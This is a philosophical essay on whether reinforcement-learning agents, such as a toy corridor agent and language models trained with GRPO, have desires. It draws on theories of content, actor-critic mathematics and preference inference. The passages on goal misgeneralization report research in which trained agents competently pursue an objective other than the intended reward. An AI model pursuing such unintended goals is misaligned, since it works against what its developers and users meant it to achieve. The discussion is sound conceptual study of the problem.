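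A critic's features can play the same role as the bird's visual state. Tracking theories treat each feature as a *vehicle*, a physical state that carries content as ink marks carry the meaning of a sentence. According to these theories, if training kept a feature because it indicated a condition in the world or helped bring that condition about, that condition is the feature's content. Because the content depends on what happened in training, the feature can later occur without the condition, and it then misrepresents the world.

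Most of these theories borrow the notion of a *function* from biology. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. A heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function in this sense. Butlin repeats an old counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Learning from feedback looks more like natural selection than like the leak, since it builds complex abilities by keeping what works. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts this kind of learning as a source of functions, and Butlin follows him.

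### Three readings of the door feature

The door feature of the agent in the corridor can be interpreted in much the same ways as the frog's signal. Suppose the agent's critic has a weight of 1 for the door and 0 for the lamp. Its door feature responds to green doors, as the frog's signal responds to small, dark, moving things. In training, a lamp was always there too, as a fly usually was for the frog, and the agent went on to collect a reward, as the frog went on to eat. So the door feature might mean that a green door is near, that a lamp is near, or that something that gives reward is near. The parallel isn't perfect, because the small dark thing in front of the frog usually *was* the fly, whereas the door and the lamp are separate objects. The frog eats the same thing whether it is after flies or small dark things, but an agent that goes to the door and stops there gets no reward.

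Karen Neander favours the reading closest to what triggers the state. On her account, a perceptual state represents what its system has the function of responding to, which for the frog is a small, dark, moving thing. *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) extends the argument to toads, using detailed neuroscience to conclude that certain cells represent a moving, wormlike stimulus at a particular place. Egan (2020) explains the appeal of this reading in *Content is pragmatic*. The cells don't respond to toad food that doesn't look like a moving worm, but they do respond to a moving wormlike thing that isn't food. By the same reasoning, the door feature represents green doors, because it wouldn't respond to a lamp on a bare wall. The three critics in the earlier table would then differ in what their valued features represent, as the feature view requires. In front of a green door with no lamp, the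 agent's perception would be correct, and the mistake would be in the weight of 1.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a signal, which she calls its *consumers*. A signal represents whatever had to be the case for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains their survival. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means frog food and is false when a lead pellet triggers it. The consumers of the door feature are the head that computes the value, the learning rule and, indirectly, the actor. Using the feature helped them do their job only when something nearby gave a reward, so the strict counterpart of frog food is a source of reward. Every such source in training was a lamp, but most of the frog's food may likewise have been flies, and Millikan doesn't conclude that the frog's signal means "fly".

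On Dretske's theory, the frog has no belief, because evolution, not learning, connected its signal to its tongue. Daniel Dennett objected that requiring learning seems arbitrary. Butlin points out, however, that without this requirement we would have to accept that thought governs a thermostat, or the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The corridor agent learns, so it meets the requirement. But Dretske's condition, that learning happened partly because the state correlated with some feature of the environment, doesn't obviously make the state about lamps rather than doors.

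### Shea's test: explaining success without a detour

Shea's theory is the most explicit about how to choose. It starts from what a system achieves rather than from its inner states. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. It is *stabilised* if producing it contributed to the evolution of such systems, to the survival of the individual, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it again. An outcome that is both is a *task function*, though for artifacts a designer's intention can replace stabilisation. Touching lamps seems to qualify, since the trained agent finds the lamp in many corridors and does so because finding lamps brought reward. Reaching green doors is just as robust, but no reward ever came from a door, so it is hard to see how that outcome could have been stabilised.

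An inner state then needs an *exploitable correlation* with some condition that matters to the task. On Shea's definition, as Tan gives it, the condition must be more or less probable given the state than it would otherwise be, and for a single reason. If half the bends in training hide a door with a lamp beside it, the chance that a lamp is round the next bend is 0.5. When the door feature is active, the chance is 1. But the same probabilities hold for the door, so correlation can't distinguish the door from the lamp.

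Shea separates them by asking which correlation explains the system's success without the help of another. The frog's signal correlates with little black things, but this explains how frogs got fed only if we add that little black things in the pond were usually nutritious. Shea calls this correlation's role *mediated*. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the feeding without that addition, so he takes "nutritious flying object" to be the content. In the corridor, the door feature's correlation with green doors explains how the agent finds lamps only if we add that lamps stand beside green doors, while its correlation with lamps explains this directly. So the door feature represents lamps, even in the critic that gives the lamp feature no weight. All three critics would have features that mean "lamp", and the agent in front of a lone green door would be misperceiving. This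 counts against the feature view, at least if "feature" means what the network responds to.

Egan thinks Shea's test depends on our preferences. The frog's signal correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious objects. These correlations are all objective, and in her view none is more direct than the others. One gives a neater explanation only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Shea anticipated this objection and replies that explanation in his theory rests on real dependence relations, as in any other science. Egan accepts that the relations are real but doubts that they single out one content. She would keep the inner states and their correlations in the explanation and treat talk of content as a convenient gloss.

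In the corridor, what the door feature represents depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to touch lamps, the feature represents lamps. If the task is to collect reward, the correlation with lamps explains success only given the further fact that lamps yield reward, and the unmediated correlation is with future reward. Touching lamps and collecting reward are both robust outcomes, and training stabilised both. Egan's objection is therefore stronger here than in the pond, where there is at least a long record of which frogs starved. Shea's answer seems good enough to rule out doors as the content, since the training program gave no reward for doors, and that fact doesn't depend on our interests. But his answer doesn't settle whether the feature represents lamps or future reward.

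### From what a feature represents to what the agent wants

Even if the door feature represents lamps, the agent might not want lamps. A smoke alarm's signal represents smoke, but the alarm doesn't want smoke. Shea's book deliberately leaves beliefs and desires aside and focuses on simpler states, such as those that guide a person's steps along a crowded street. For desire, we also need an account of what makes a particular outcome the one that would satisfy it.

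Dretske proposes that a desire is a state that makes an outcome reinforcing. Food reinforces whatever a hungry rat did to get it but has much less effect on a rat that has just eaten, so hunger is a desire for food. Jamie Whyte's *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) gives a similar account but adds that the outcome must end the desire. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) reconstructs the account as saying that G satisfies a desire when the desire causes an action, the action brings about G, G makes the desire go away, and the desire is then more likely to cause the same action next time. If I want chocolate, go to the fridge and eat some, the chocolate ends the craving and makes me more likely to try the fridge the next time I want chocolate. The reinforcement condition matters because a desire can also end without being satisfied. A glass of sour milk can put someone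 off food altogether, but it won't make her more likely to drink sour milk the next time she is hungry.

On this account, the frog's hunger is for food, because a fly ends it and a pellet presumably doesn't. If we interpret the signal by the conditions in which acting on it satisfies the hunger, the signal means food too.

The corridor agent fits less well, because none of its states comes and goes as hunger does. A reward of 10 counts as much on the hundredth lamp as on the first. Early in training, when the critic's estimates are close to zero, touching a lamp gives an error of about 10, so it strongly reinforces what led to it. It also ends the episode and therefore the pursuit, so lamps pass both of Whyte's tests. Late in training, neither the sight of the door nor touching the lamp passes both. Seeing the door still reinforces, with an error of 0.93, but doesn't end the pursuit. Touching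 the lamp ends the pursuit but produces no error, so it reinforces nothing. One could say the desire got its content early and kept it. But if the desire is whatever state *currently* makes lamps reinforcing, the best candidate is the critic's underestimate of them, and the agent would gradually stop wanting lamps as it learned to predict them.

Whyte worried about a different mismatch. Suppose Prema wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations. Imitations would end her craving and reinforce whatever she did to get them, yet they aren't what she wants. Whyte's solution was to ask what would still satisfy and reinforce however much her perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what Prema wants. Another solution limits basic desires to desires for one's own sensations, such as a cherry-like taste, which can't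 be imitated. The improvement test is less troublesome for an agent whose reward comes from a program, because the program rewards contact with a lamp however well the agent perceives. Limiting basic desires to sensations has a less welcome result for such an agent. Its closest equivalent to the taste is receiving the 10, so it would want that in every game.

Whyte uses beliefs to extend his account from these basic desires to others, such as a wish for cremation. Basic desires determine what certain beliefs mean, and these beliefs determine what other desires are for. Chandler argues that this can't get started, because Whyte's rule for interpreting a belief depends on the satisfaction conditions of *every* desire it might combine with, including those still to be explained. He also notes that true beliefs can guarantee more than the person cares about. For example, the corridor agent's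 successful walk to the lamp also guarantees that it arrives at a green door.

David Papineau, in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), takes a desire's satisfaction condition to be the effect that the desire has the function of producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such views as a variant of the action theory, on which a desire has the function of moving someone to act even if it fails to. But the state that makes the agent approach has a chain of effects, from the first step past the bend to the view of the lamp, contact with it and the reward, and all of these helped to preserve the state. Papineau has suggested that only a creature with separate beliefs and desires has states with precise content, so the frog's signal may have no precise content. If so, the same is probably true of an agent whose critic plays part of both roles.

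### A pole, a prediction and the content of an error

Of these writers, only Tan applies Shea's conditions in detail to an actor-critic program, one that balances a pole on a cart. The trained program keeps the pole up whether it leans left or right, so the outcome is robust. A program that always pushed right would succeed only if a hinge stopped the pole from leaning left. Learning stabilised the outcome, unlike the escape of a mechanical ball that bounces around in a box until it happens to leave through a hole. The remaining condition is that the program's internal quantities correlate with something relevant and that the program exploits the correlation.

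Tan argues that the prediction error, r − Vᵢ, meets this condition because, by construction, it always matches the difference between the reward received and the reward the critic expected. Tan rejects the rival reading, on which the error represents the difference between the reward received and the *true* average reward for that push, because that difference would give no reason to change the estimate. Suppose a push pays 1 on average and the critic's estimate is 0.2. The differences from the estimate average 0.8, which moves the estimate up. The differences from the true average come to zero over many trials, however wrong the estimate is. So the learning rule works because the error measures the gap between the reward and the critic's own estimate.

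This agrees with the thesis in the title of Shea's 2012 paper, that reward prediction error signals are meta-representational. A representation is *meta-representational* if it is about another representation, and the error signal is partly about the value the critic assigned. Tan reports that Shea gives such signals two kinds of content. One is a claim that the reward was higher or lower than expected, which can be false. The other is an instruction to change the estimate by a corresponding amount, which the system may fail to carry out. Tan similarly reads Vᵢ as an estimate of the average payoff if the program chose that push many times, and this estimate can also be wrong.

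None of this content is about the pole, and adding the missing value of the next situation doesn't help. The error then indicates only that the outlook for reward has improved or worsened, as when the critic's estimate rose from 6 to 7 in the corridor. This content is about the world in a thin sense, since the rewards come from outside the program. Tan mentions the pole in the task function, but a task function belongs to the whole program, and it doesn't follow that r, V or δ represents the task. The reward of 1 per step can indicate at most that the pole hasn't yet fallen too far. To find more specific content, we have to ask the same questions about the features that respond to the cart and pole as we asked about the door feature.

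### Which goals reinforcement learning produces

Butlin gives the task a larger role. He thinks Dretske's theory of agency counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to output "panda" because some pattern of its activity correlated with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't pursue anything. In this *supervised* learning, a trainer supplies the right answer for each picture, and the network's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it must learn to reach situations where more reward is available, even if some steps along the way earn nothing.

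For Butlin, a system is an agent if it responds selectively to its inputs because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to *instrumental value*. Such a process uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. Several sorts of learning algorithm meet this condition, including those that pass credit back along a sequence of actions, look ahead with a learned model, or average the total reward that followed each action. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't meet it, because its choices never change its situation. A network that learns to copy a trained agent's choices by supervised learning doesn't meet it either. The copy may behave exactly like the agent, but a process sensitive to instrumental value shaped it only through the data.

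Agents, in this sense, have goals as well as parts with functions. A heart has the function of pumping, and a feature in AlexNet also has a function, but neither has goals. A reinforcement learner has goals because we can explain its outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode, and only the whole system, interacting with its environment, can make that contribution. It keeps its goals after its weights stop changing, because learning still explains its outputs. This gives the historical approach an advantage over theories that need a live learning signal, which an agent with frozen weights may not have.

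The corridor agent meets Butlin's conditions, since the credit from a lamp reaches steps taken long before. But the only goal his argument supports for it is greater cumulative reward. He describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to that reward, and gives no reason to single out lamps. The agent's steps persisted by leading to lamps, but only because lamps gave reward, and the explanation in terms of reward applies to every agent, not just to those in this game. Butlin also warns that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way instead of from habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he allows that systems that search forward with a model of their environment may act for reasons, but the corridor agent has no such model. It has a goal in Butlin's sense, but calling that goal a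 desire would take further argument.

### When two conditions never come apart

Most of these theories favour the lamp over the door by appealing to what explains the agent's success, but the agent's history may not distinguish the lamp from the door. Jerry Fodor raised this objection to theories based on natural selection. If flies and small dark moving things always occurred together in the pond, any frog that snapped at one also snapped at the other, so selection could not favour frogs that were after flies over frogs that were after small dark moving things. Likewise, every training corridor with a lamp had a green door, so the agent approached both whenever it approached either.

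The standard reply is that selection can causally depend on one of two features even when it can't separate them. Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that sifts balls through holes of decreasing size. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their size lets them through. In the corridor, the program checks for contact with the lamp, so the agent would still receive the 10 without the door but not without the lamp. The lamp therefore caused the reward, and training kept the agent's states for their connection with lamps.

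This is a good reply to the claim that there is no difference between lamps and doors in the agent's history, but it leaves open whether the difference affected the agent. The textbook learning rule changes the weights for the door and the lamp equally whenever both are in view, whichever object the program checks for.

Suppose two training programs each give a reward of 10 when the agent steps on the square in front of the lamp and the green door, one because a lamp is there and the other because a green door is there. If two identical networks start with the same random numbers and each trains on one of the programs, every screen, action and reward will be the same, so they will finish with the same weights. If the cause of the reward determines content, one agent wants lamps and the other wants green doors, though they are internally identical and would behave identically in the same new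 corridor. A tracking theorist can accept this. A real coin and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history, and Butlin and Shea both accept that history matters in the case of *Swampman*, an exact replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp and has no past. But the result is awkward for a theory of desire, because we usually ascribe desires to predict and explain what someone will do.

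A defender might say that the learning *was* sensitive to the lamp, because it would have responded if the lamp and door had appeared separately. Suppose that doors with no lamp begin to alternate with ordinary ones, and that each update moves the weights by a tenth of the error. A critic that started with a weight of 0.5 on each feature would have about 0.26 on the door and 0.62 on the lamp after ten of each kind of door, and the weights would keep shifting towards 0 and 1. This is a real disposition, and it corresponds to the way the bird's learning depended on red pellets. But the second network has the same disposition. It too would have shifted towards the lamp in the first program, but would have shifted towards the door in its own, where doors are rewarded. Both networks are disposed to follow the reward, so the preference for lamps belongs to the network together with the program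 that trained it.

The causal reply succeeds if the training program may help to determine content, and fails if content must depend on differences that affected the agent's learning. On the stricter standard, training can favor one condition over another as the content only if the two varied independently. The corridor agent's history rules out many readings, because the agent received evidence that bare corridor gives no reward and that walking past the lamp is worse than touching it, but it received no evidence that would distinguish a lamp from a lamp beside a green door.

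## The case against the critic: content from behaviour, or no desire at all

The feature view and the tracking theories disagree about what the critic's features represent, but both assume that those features matter to what the agent wants. There is a strong case against that assumption. When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic affects behaviour only through training, and under one standard way of computing the learning signal, its contribution to the actor's update averages out to zero.

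### The baseline argument

The simplest way to train an actor is to let it act, add up the discounted rewards that follow, and make the action more probable in proportion to that return. Researchers usually subtract a number from the return first. This number, the *baseline*, may depend on the present situation but not on the action. After the actor takes action a in situation s, its weights change in proportion to

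(G − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

Here G is the return, b(s) is the baseline, and π(a|s) is the probability the actor gives to action a in state s. The last factor, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable. The baseline is usually the critic's value, V(s).

To find the baseline's average effect, weight its contribution for each action by the action's probability and add up. Since ∇log π(a|s) equals ∇π(a|s) divided by π(a|s), the probabilities cancel:

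Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so changing the weights cannot change the sum. The proof doesn't require the baseline to be accurate, and would hold even if the baseline depended only on an irrelevant feature, such as the wallpaper.

Suppose the corridor agent is at a fork. Continuing leads to a return of 7, turning back leads to a return of 5, and the agent does each half the time. If a single weight controls the choice, ∇log π is 0.5 for continuing and −0.5 for turning back. A positive update to the weight then makes continuing more probable.

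| Baseline | Update after going on | Update after turning back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −46.5 | 47.5 | 0.5 |

A baseline of 6 makes learning much faster, because every attempt pushes the weight the right way. With a baseline of 100, the pushes vary enormously from one attempt to the next, but the average push is the same for all three baselines.

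When λ is 1, the credit for an action is the return minus V(s), so the critic serves only as a baseline. The actor's expected update is then the same whether the critic assigns high value to doors or to lamps. Sutton and Barto don't count such a method as actor-critic in their textbook, because they reserve the word "critic" for a value estimate that also helps assess where an action led.

The result has some limits. If the actor and critic share a trunk, training the critic changes the features available to the actor. PPO also caps how far one round of updates can move an action's probability. Whether the cap applies depends partly on the sign of the advantage, which depends on the baseline, so the cancellation is no longer exact. And even when the average update is the same, noise may lead two actors to different policies that earn the same reward.

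Arpaly and Schroeder can accept all of this, because they don't locate desire in expected reward. Pober does, so this is a greater threat to his theory. However, the relevant state on his theory is the rise in expected reward when a cue appears, which depends on V(s′) as well as V(s).

### How bootstrapping lets the critic steer

The next situation depends on the action, so its value can't serve as a baseline. Suppose that at the fork the critic assigns a value of 7 to the view ahead and 5 to the view behind. A one-step TD error then favours going ahead. If the critic had these values the wrong way round, the error would teach the actor to turn back. Using an estimate in place of rewards that haven't yet arrived is called *bootstrapping*.

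*Generalised advantage estimation*, the sum of TD errors that shrinks each by γλ per step, lets the designer choose how much to bootstrap. Collecting the terms of that sum gives

advantage = Σ (γλ)ᵏ rₖ + (1 − λ) Σ γᵏ λᵏ⁻¹ V(sₖ) − V(s₀)

The first sum starts at k = 0 and the second at k = 1. The last term is the baseline. The middle term contains the critic's values for the situations that the action led to, and its factor of 1 − λ determines how much those values influence the result. At λ = 1 the middle term vanishes. At λ = 0 the two sums reduce to the immediate reward and the value of the next situation.

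Most agents use something in between. Suppose the critic is accurate and the only reward comes from touching the lamp, k steps after the action. Before the baseline is subtracted, the reward supplies a share λᵏ of the action's credit, and the critic's estimates along the way supply the rest. With λ at 0.95, an action ten steps before the lamp gets about 60% of its credit from the reward. An action 35 steps before gets about 17%, so early in a long corridor most of the credit comes from the critic's estimates.

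Two considerations weaken the apparent conclusion that the critic's features determine what the agent wants. An accurate critic adds no preferences to the agent's, because its estimate for the next situation is the return the agent could expect from there. The critic can lead the actor away from reward only where its estimates are wrong, and further training tends to correct those errors.

Whether or not the critic is accurate, it trains the actor only through its output, and the actor never receives the features behind that output. The three critics that weight the door and the lamp differently give the same outputs throughout training. If three identical actors with the same random numbers trained alongside them, each actor would receive the same updates and end with the same weights. On the feature view, the three agents would want different things. Yet once their weights were frozen,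 they would act identically in every corridor, even those where the lamp and the door are far apart.

A defender of the feature view can reply that the three critics would rarely have the same history, because a critic's features determine how it extends what it has learned to places it has not yet assessed. After the agent's first few lamps, a critic that responds to greenness will raise its estimate for every green door, and the actor will be credited for approaching doors. If approaching doors never reduces reward, the habit may stay. So with λ below 1, the critic's features can help select one of several equally rewarded policies. They would also matter if training resumed in corridors with lone doors, where the three critics disagree. This is a good reply, but it concerns what caused the actor's habits. Once the habits are in place, we could describe them without mentioning the critic.

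### Choosing actions without a critic

When training ends, engineers can delete a separate critic without changing the agent's behaviour, because the actor computes action probabilities from pixels without using the critic's values. If the desire is supposed to explain why the agent walks down the corridor today, a deleted critic can't be part of the explanation, except by having shaped the actor during training.

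Butlin makes a related point about experiences that feel good or bad in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. An agent without a world model receives its reward after it has processed the input and acted, so the reward changes the weights but not how the network processed that input. If an experience has to arise during the processing, then it can't involve using that reward to evaluate the input. Butlin limits the point by noting that some networks receive past rewards as part of their input and use them to adjust their next actions without changing their weights.

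He also contrasts such agents with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. AlphaGo's value network assesses possible future positions, and these assessments affect which move the program makes even after training has ended, so deleting the network would change its play. The same is true of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. The argument from deletion doesn't apply to these systems because their learned value functions help select actions, as the actor does in the corridor agent.

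Some agents never have a learned critic. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, a language model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The group's average takes the place of the critic's estimate, V(s), so no network has to predict it.

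This saves a lot of computation, because the critic for a language model is usually another model of similar size. Some methods still use a critic, such as VAPO, which ByteDance published in 2025 and which trains models on reasoning problems with a learned value model. So two language models could learn to solve the same problems, one with a critic and one without. On the feature view, we could identify desires only in the model with a critic.

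Reward theorists can reply in different ways. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory doesn't depend on a critic, since it ties desire to received reward, and GRPO uses received rewards. But the grader is an outside program, so it is again unclear whether the model itself represents anything as a reward. Pober's theory requires a reward system that *expects* things to be rewarding. The average of eight scores is a kind of expectation, but it is computed only after the answers exist and doesn't respond to any cue, so his theory seems to imply that GRPO alone gives a model no desires.

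The frozen corridor agent is a problem for both versions of the theory, because an agent that no longer learns has no learning signal. A reward theorist could say that the agent is still organised to produce one as long as someone keeps the critic and the learning rule and could switch them on again. But if someone deletes the critic for good, the theory implies that the agent loses its desire with no change in behaviour. Those who treat desire as a natural kind can accept this, since things of different kinds can look alike, as gold and fool's gold do. Still, most people would expect the loss of every desire to make some difference to what an agent does.

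Butlin's historical account avoids this problem, although he grants that the rival view, on which an agent must still be able to learn, has some appeal. On his account, the training signal matters as part of the agent's past, and a critic matters only if the training used one.

### A critic that receives more than the actor

In *asymmetric* actor-critic training, unlike the cases so far, the actor and critic receive different observations. Pinto and colleagues developed the method in 2017 for robots that learn in simulation. The critic received the full state of the simulator, including the exact positions of objects, while the actor received only camera images. This let the critic give better estimates, and the actor could later run on a real robot, which has no access to those exact positions.

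Suppose the corridor agent's critic receives a list of numbers that includes the distance to the nearest lamp, while the actor receives the screen image. The critic has no feature for greenness, because its input contains no information about colour, but the actor may steer entirely by the colour of the door. The agent wants to be close to a lamp if the critic's features fix the content of its desire, but it may want green doors if the actor's features do.

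The critic can distinguish some situations that the actor cannot. Suppose half of the closed green doors hide a lamp. The critic assigns a value of 7 to a position in front of a door with a lamp behind it and 1 to a position in front of an empty one. The actor receives the same image in both cases, so the two values average out and it learns to approach closed doors as though each were worth 4. The critic's distinction so makes no difference to anything the agent can do.

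The asymmetric agent is awkward for Schroeder's account of content, on which a single capacity serves perception, belief and desire, because the capacity that feeds its learning signal and the capacity that guides its actions belong to different networks with different inputs. One could treat the critic as a teacher outside the agent, like a driving instructor with an extra mirror. A learner doesn't acquire desires about what appears in the instructor's mirror. But if the asymmetric critic is only a teacher, an ordinary separate critic seems to be only a teacher too, since it is also left behind when training ends.

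Instead of redrawing the boundary, the reward theorist can better reply that human desires also depend partly on information that people can't perceive as such. Hunger responds to blood sugar, but people find food by its look and smell. In the same way, the asymmetric agent could want lamps and use green doors to find them, with the actor's features serving as something like beliefs. On this reading, asymmetric training makes the content of the desire clearer, because the critic has a lamp feature and no door feature. The drawback is that the agent's behaviour can permanently conflict with its supposed desire. Given a choice between a lone green door at one end of a corridor and a lamp at the other, it may go to the door every time.

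### Reading desire from behaviour

An agent that goes to the door every time seems to want the door. The action theory, which equates desire with a disposition to act, supports this reading. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a creature has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Both theories let us ignore the critic and treat agents the same way whether their critics are frozen, deleted, asymmetric or never existed.

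Some writers on AI deliberately use "want" this way. The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats wanting as a pattern of behaviour and makes no claim about a system's internal states. In that sense, a program that plays chess well already shows some wanting.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define the idea formally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue something other than the training reward. They call the training reward R the *intended objective*, and the different reward R′ that the agent appears to optimise its *behavioural objective*.

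The definition compares two hypotheses about a *trajectory*, which is the record of the situations an agent passed through and the actions it took. On one hypothesis the trajectory comes from an *agent* that pursues some reward function. On the other it comes from a *device*, a policy that simply maps inputs to outputs and optimises nothing. Each hypothesis needs a prior, which states how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone looks at the evidence. It also needs a likelihood, which states how probable the trajectory would be if that reward function or device were the right one. Adding up over all reward functions gives

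p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R)

where τ is the trajectory and η_agt is the prior. The device hypothesis has a matching sum, p_dev(τ). A policy's goal misgeneralises if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. One can then infer which objectives the agent probably has from η_agt(R|τ), which is proportional to p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R).

A common choice of likelihood makes a trajectory's probability proportional to e raised to the reward that R assigns to it, so the agent usually, but not always, acts to get high reward. Suppose we think it equally likely that the corridor agent pursues lamps (1 for reaching a lamp) or doors (1 for reaching a green door). In training corridors the two always go together, so both objectives give each trajectory the same probability, and even a million training episodes would leave us at fifty-fifty. If the lamp is instead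 at one end and the door at the other, each walk to the door multiplies the odds in favour of doors by e, or about 2.7. After five such walks, the probability that the agent pursues doors is above 99%.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid of squares, where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. One policy went to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. Its probability of being an agent was above 99.9%, so it counted as pursuing the wrong goal. Another policy had memorised a route from a fixed starting point and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere. Its probability of being an agent was about 7%. The definition therefore distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure, as we want a theory of desire to do.

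The definition does not mention a critic. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the actor and critic favoured different proxies. They note that such a mismatch could lead to a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

They also acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over objectives is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside toy worlds. For their larger experiments they propose an objective that fits the behaviour and accept that others may fit too. Interpretationists face a similar problem. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, observes that an account that ascribes representations on the basis of behaviour needs some coherence among them from the start. If an agent went to the door in bright corridors and to the lamp in dim ones, an interpreter would have little basis for ascribing representations to it, but someone looking for real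 internal representations could still find them.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in a setting meant for inferring human preferences. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. The observer knows her policy completely and has to infer the reward function and planner from it.

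The proof is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. So every reward function is compatible with everything she does. In ordinary cases of ambiguity, watching someone in more environments narrows down the candidates, but here it need not help, because the observer already knows what she would do everywhere. If she asked a helper to serve her preferences, the helper couldn't rule out making a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

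Several of these pairs fit a corridor agent that always walks to the lamp:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To touch lamps | It plans well |
| To avoid lamps | It always does what serves its aims worst |
| Nothing | It follows its policy regardless of reward |
| To take each particular step it takes | It picks whatever pays at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table can be described with the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The pair in the second row is almost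 as simple as the one in the first, because they differ only by two changes of sign.

They argue that for a human, the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, since it has to describe her biases separately from her aims. The problem is milder for a good corridor agent, whose policy may follow from a short description such as "plan well and touch lamps". The sensible pair is then roughly as simple as the others, so simplicity still doesn't decide between them. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable.

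Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. The definition of a behavioural objective contains one, since it assumes that behaviour is more likely the more reward it earns. This rules out the perverse agent that hates lamps and always fails to avoid them. The comparison with devices treats the third row of the table as a real possibility, but its verdict depends partly on the priors. This won't trouble an interpretationist. Davidson and Dennett hold that treating a creature as broadly rational is part of ascribing desires to it, and that the assumption doesn't need independent support from the evidence. Humans seem to share such assumptions, as they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

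For the reward theorist, the result is an argument for looking inside the agent. The corridor agent's learning rule excludes the reading on which the agent hates the lamp, because a learner that hated the reward would have the sign of its updates reversed. The rule also counts against the reading on which the agent wants nothing, if one thinks that being organised to learn from reward is enough for desire. Tan's argument about the order of the subtraction supports the same conclusions. But we can infer from the sign only that the agent learned towards reward, and the sign was the same in front of the lamp as in front of the door. To decide whether the agent wants the lamp or the door, the reward theorist has to return to the critic's features, the causes of the reward or the agent's behaviour when the objects are apart.

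### An agent that wants nothing

The remaining possibility is that the corridor agent has no desires for these theories to describe. We call it an agent only by convention. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers used the word for learned policies as early as 1995, before anyone could have had modern neural networks in mind. The essay treats reinforcement learning's success in games and robotics as only weak evidence that it produces agent-like thinking.

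Butlin thinks reinforcement learning agents are correctly called agents, but he doubts that they have desires. Agency in his sense requires only learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. A system can learn this way without a critic or any state that represents a goal.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing*, a set of teaching slides, sets out two further conditions for desire from Butlin's 2024 paper on *language agents*, which are programs that combine a language model with memory and a way to act. First, the system must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its choice of action is subject to the standard of whether the action serves the objective. Second, it must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. A shared reward signal behind all of its desires would help, as would frustration that prompts it to drop desires that clash, or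 reflection on which desires to endorse.

The slides' main example is a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model that receives the character's goals in every prompt. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents but doubts that they have desires, because the designers fixed their goals and the characters' periodic reflection revises their memories but not the goals. He adds that they are still closer to having desires than standard reinforcement learning agents, because they represent their goals explicitly. A standard agent's goal is only implicit in its reward signal.

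On these conditions the corridor agent very probably wants nothing. Its actor maps a screen to probabilities, and the calculation includes no objective that the result could serve well or badly. If lamps stopped giving reward after learning had ended, the agent would keep walking to them. Psychologists would call that a habit rather than goal-directed behaviour. The coherence condition barely applies to an agent with only one pursuit. A planning agent does better on the first condition, since it selects actions by their predicted results.

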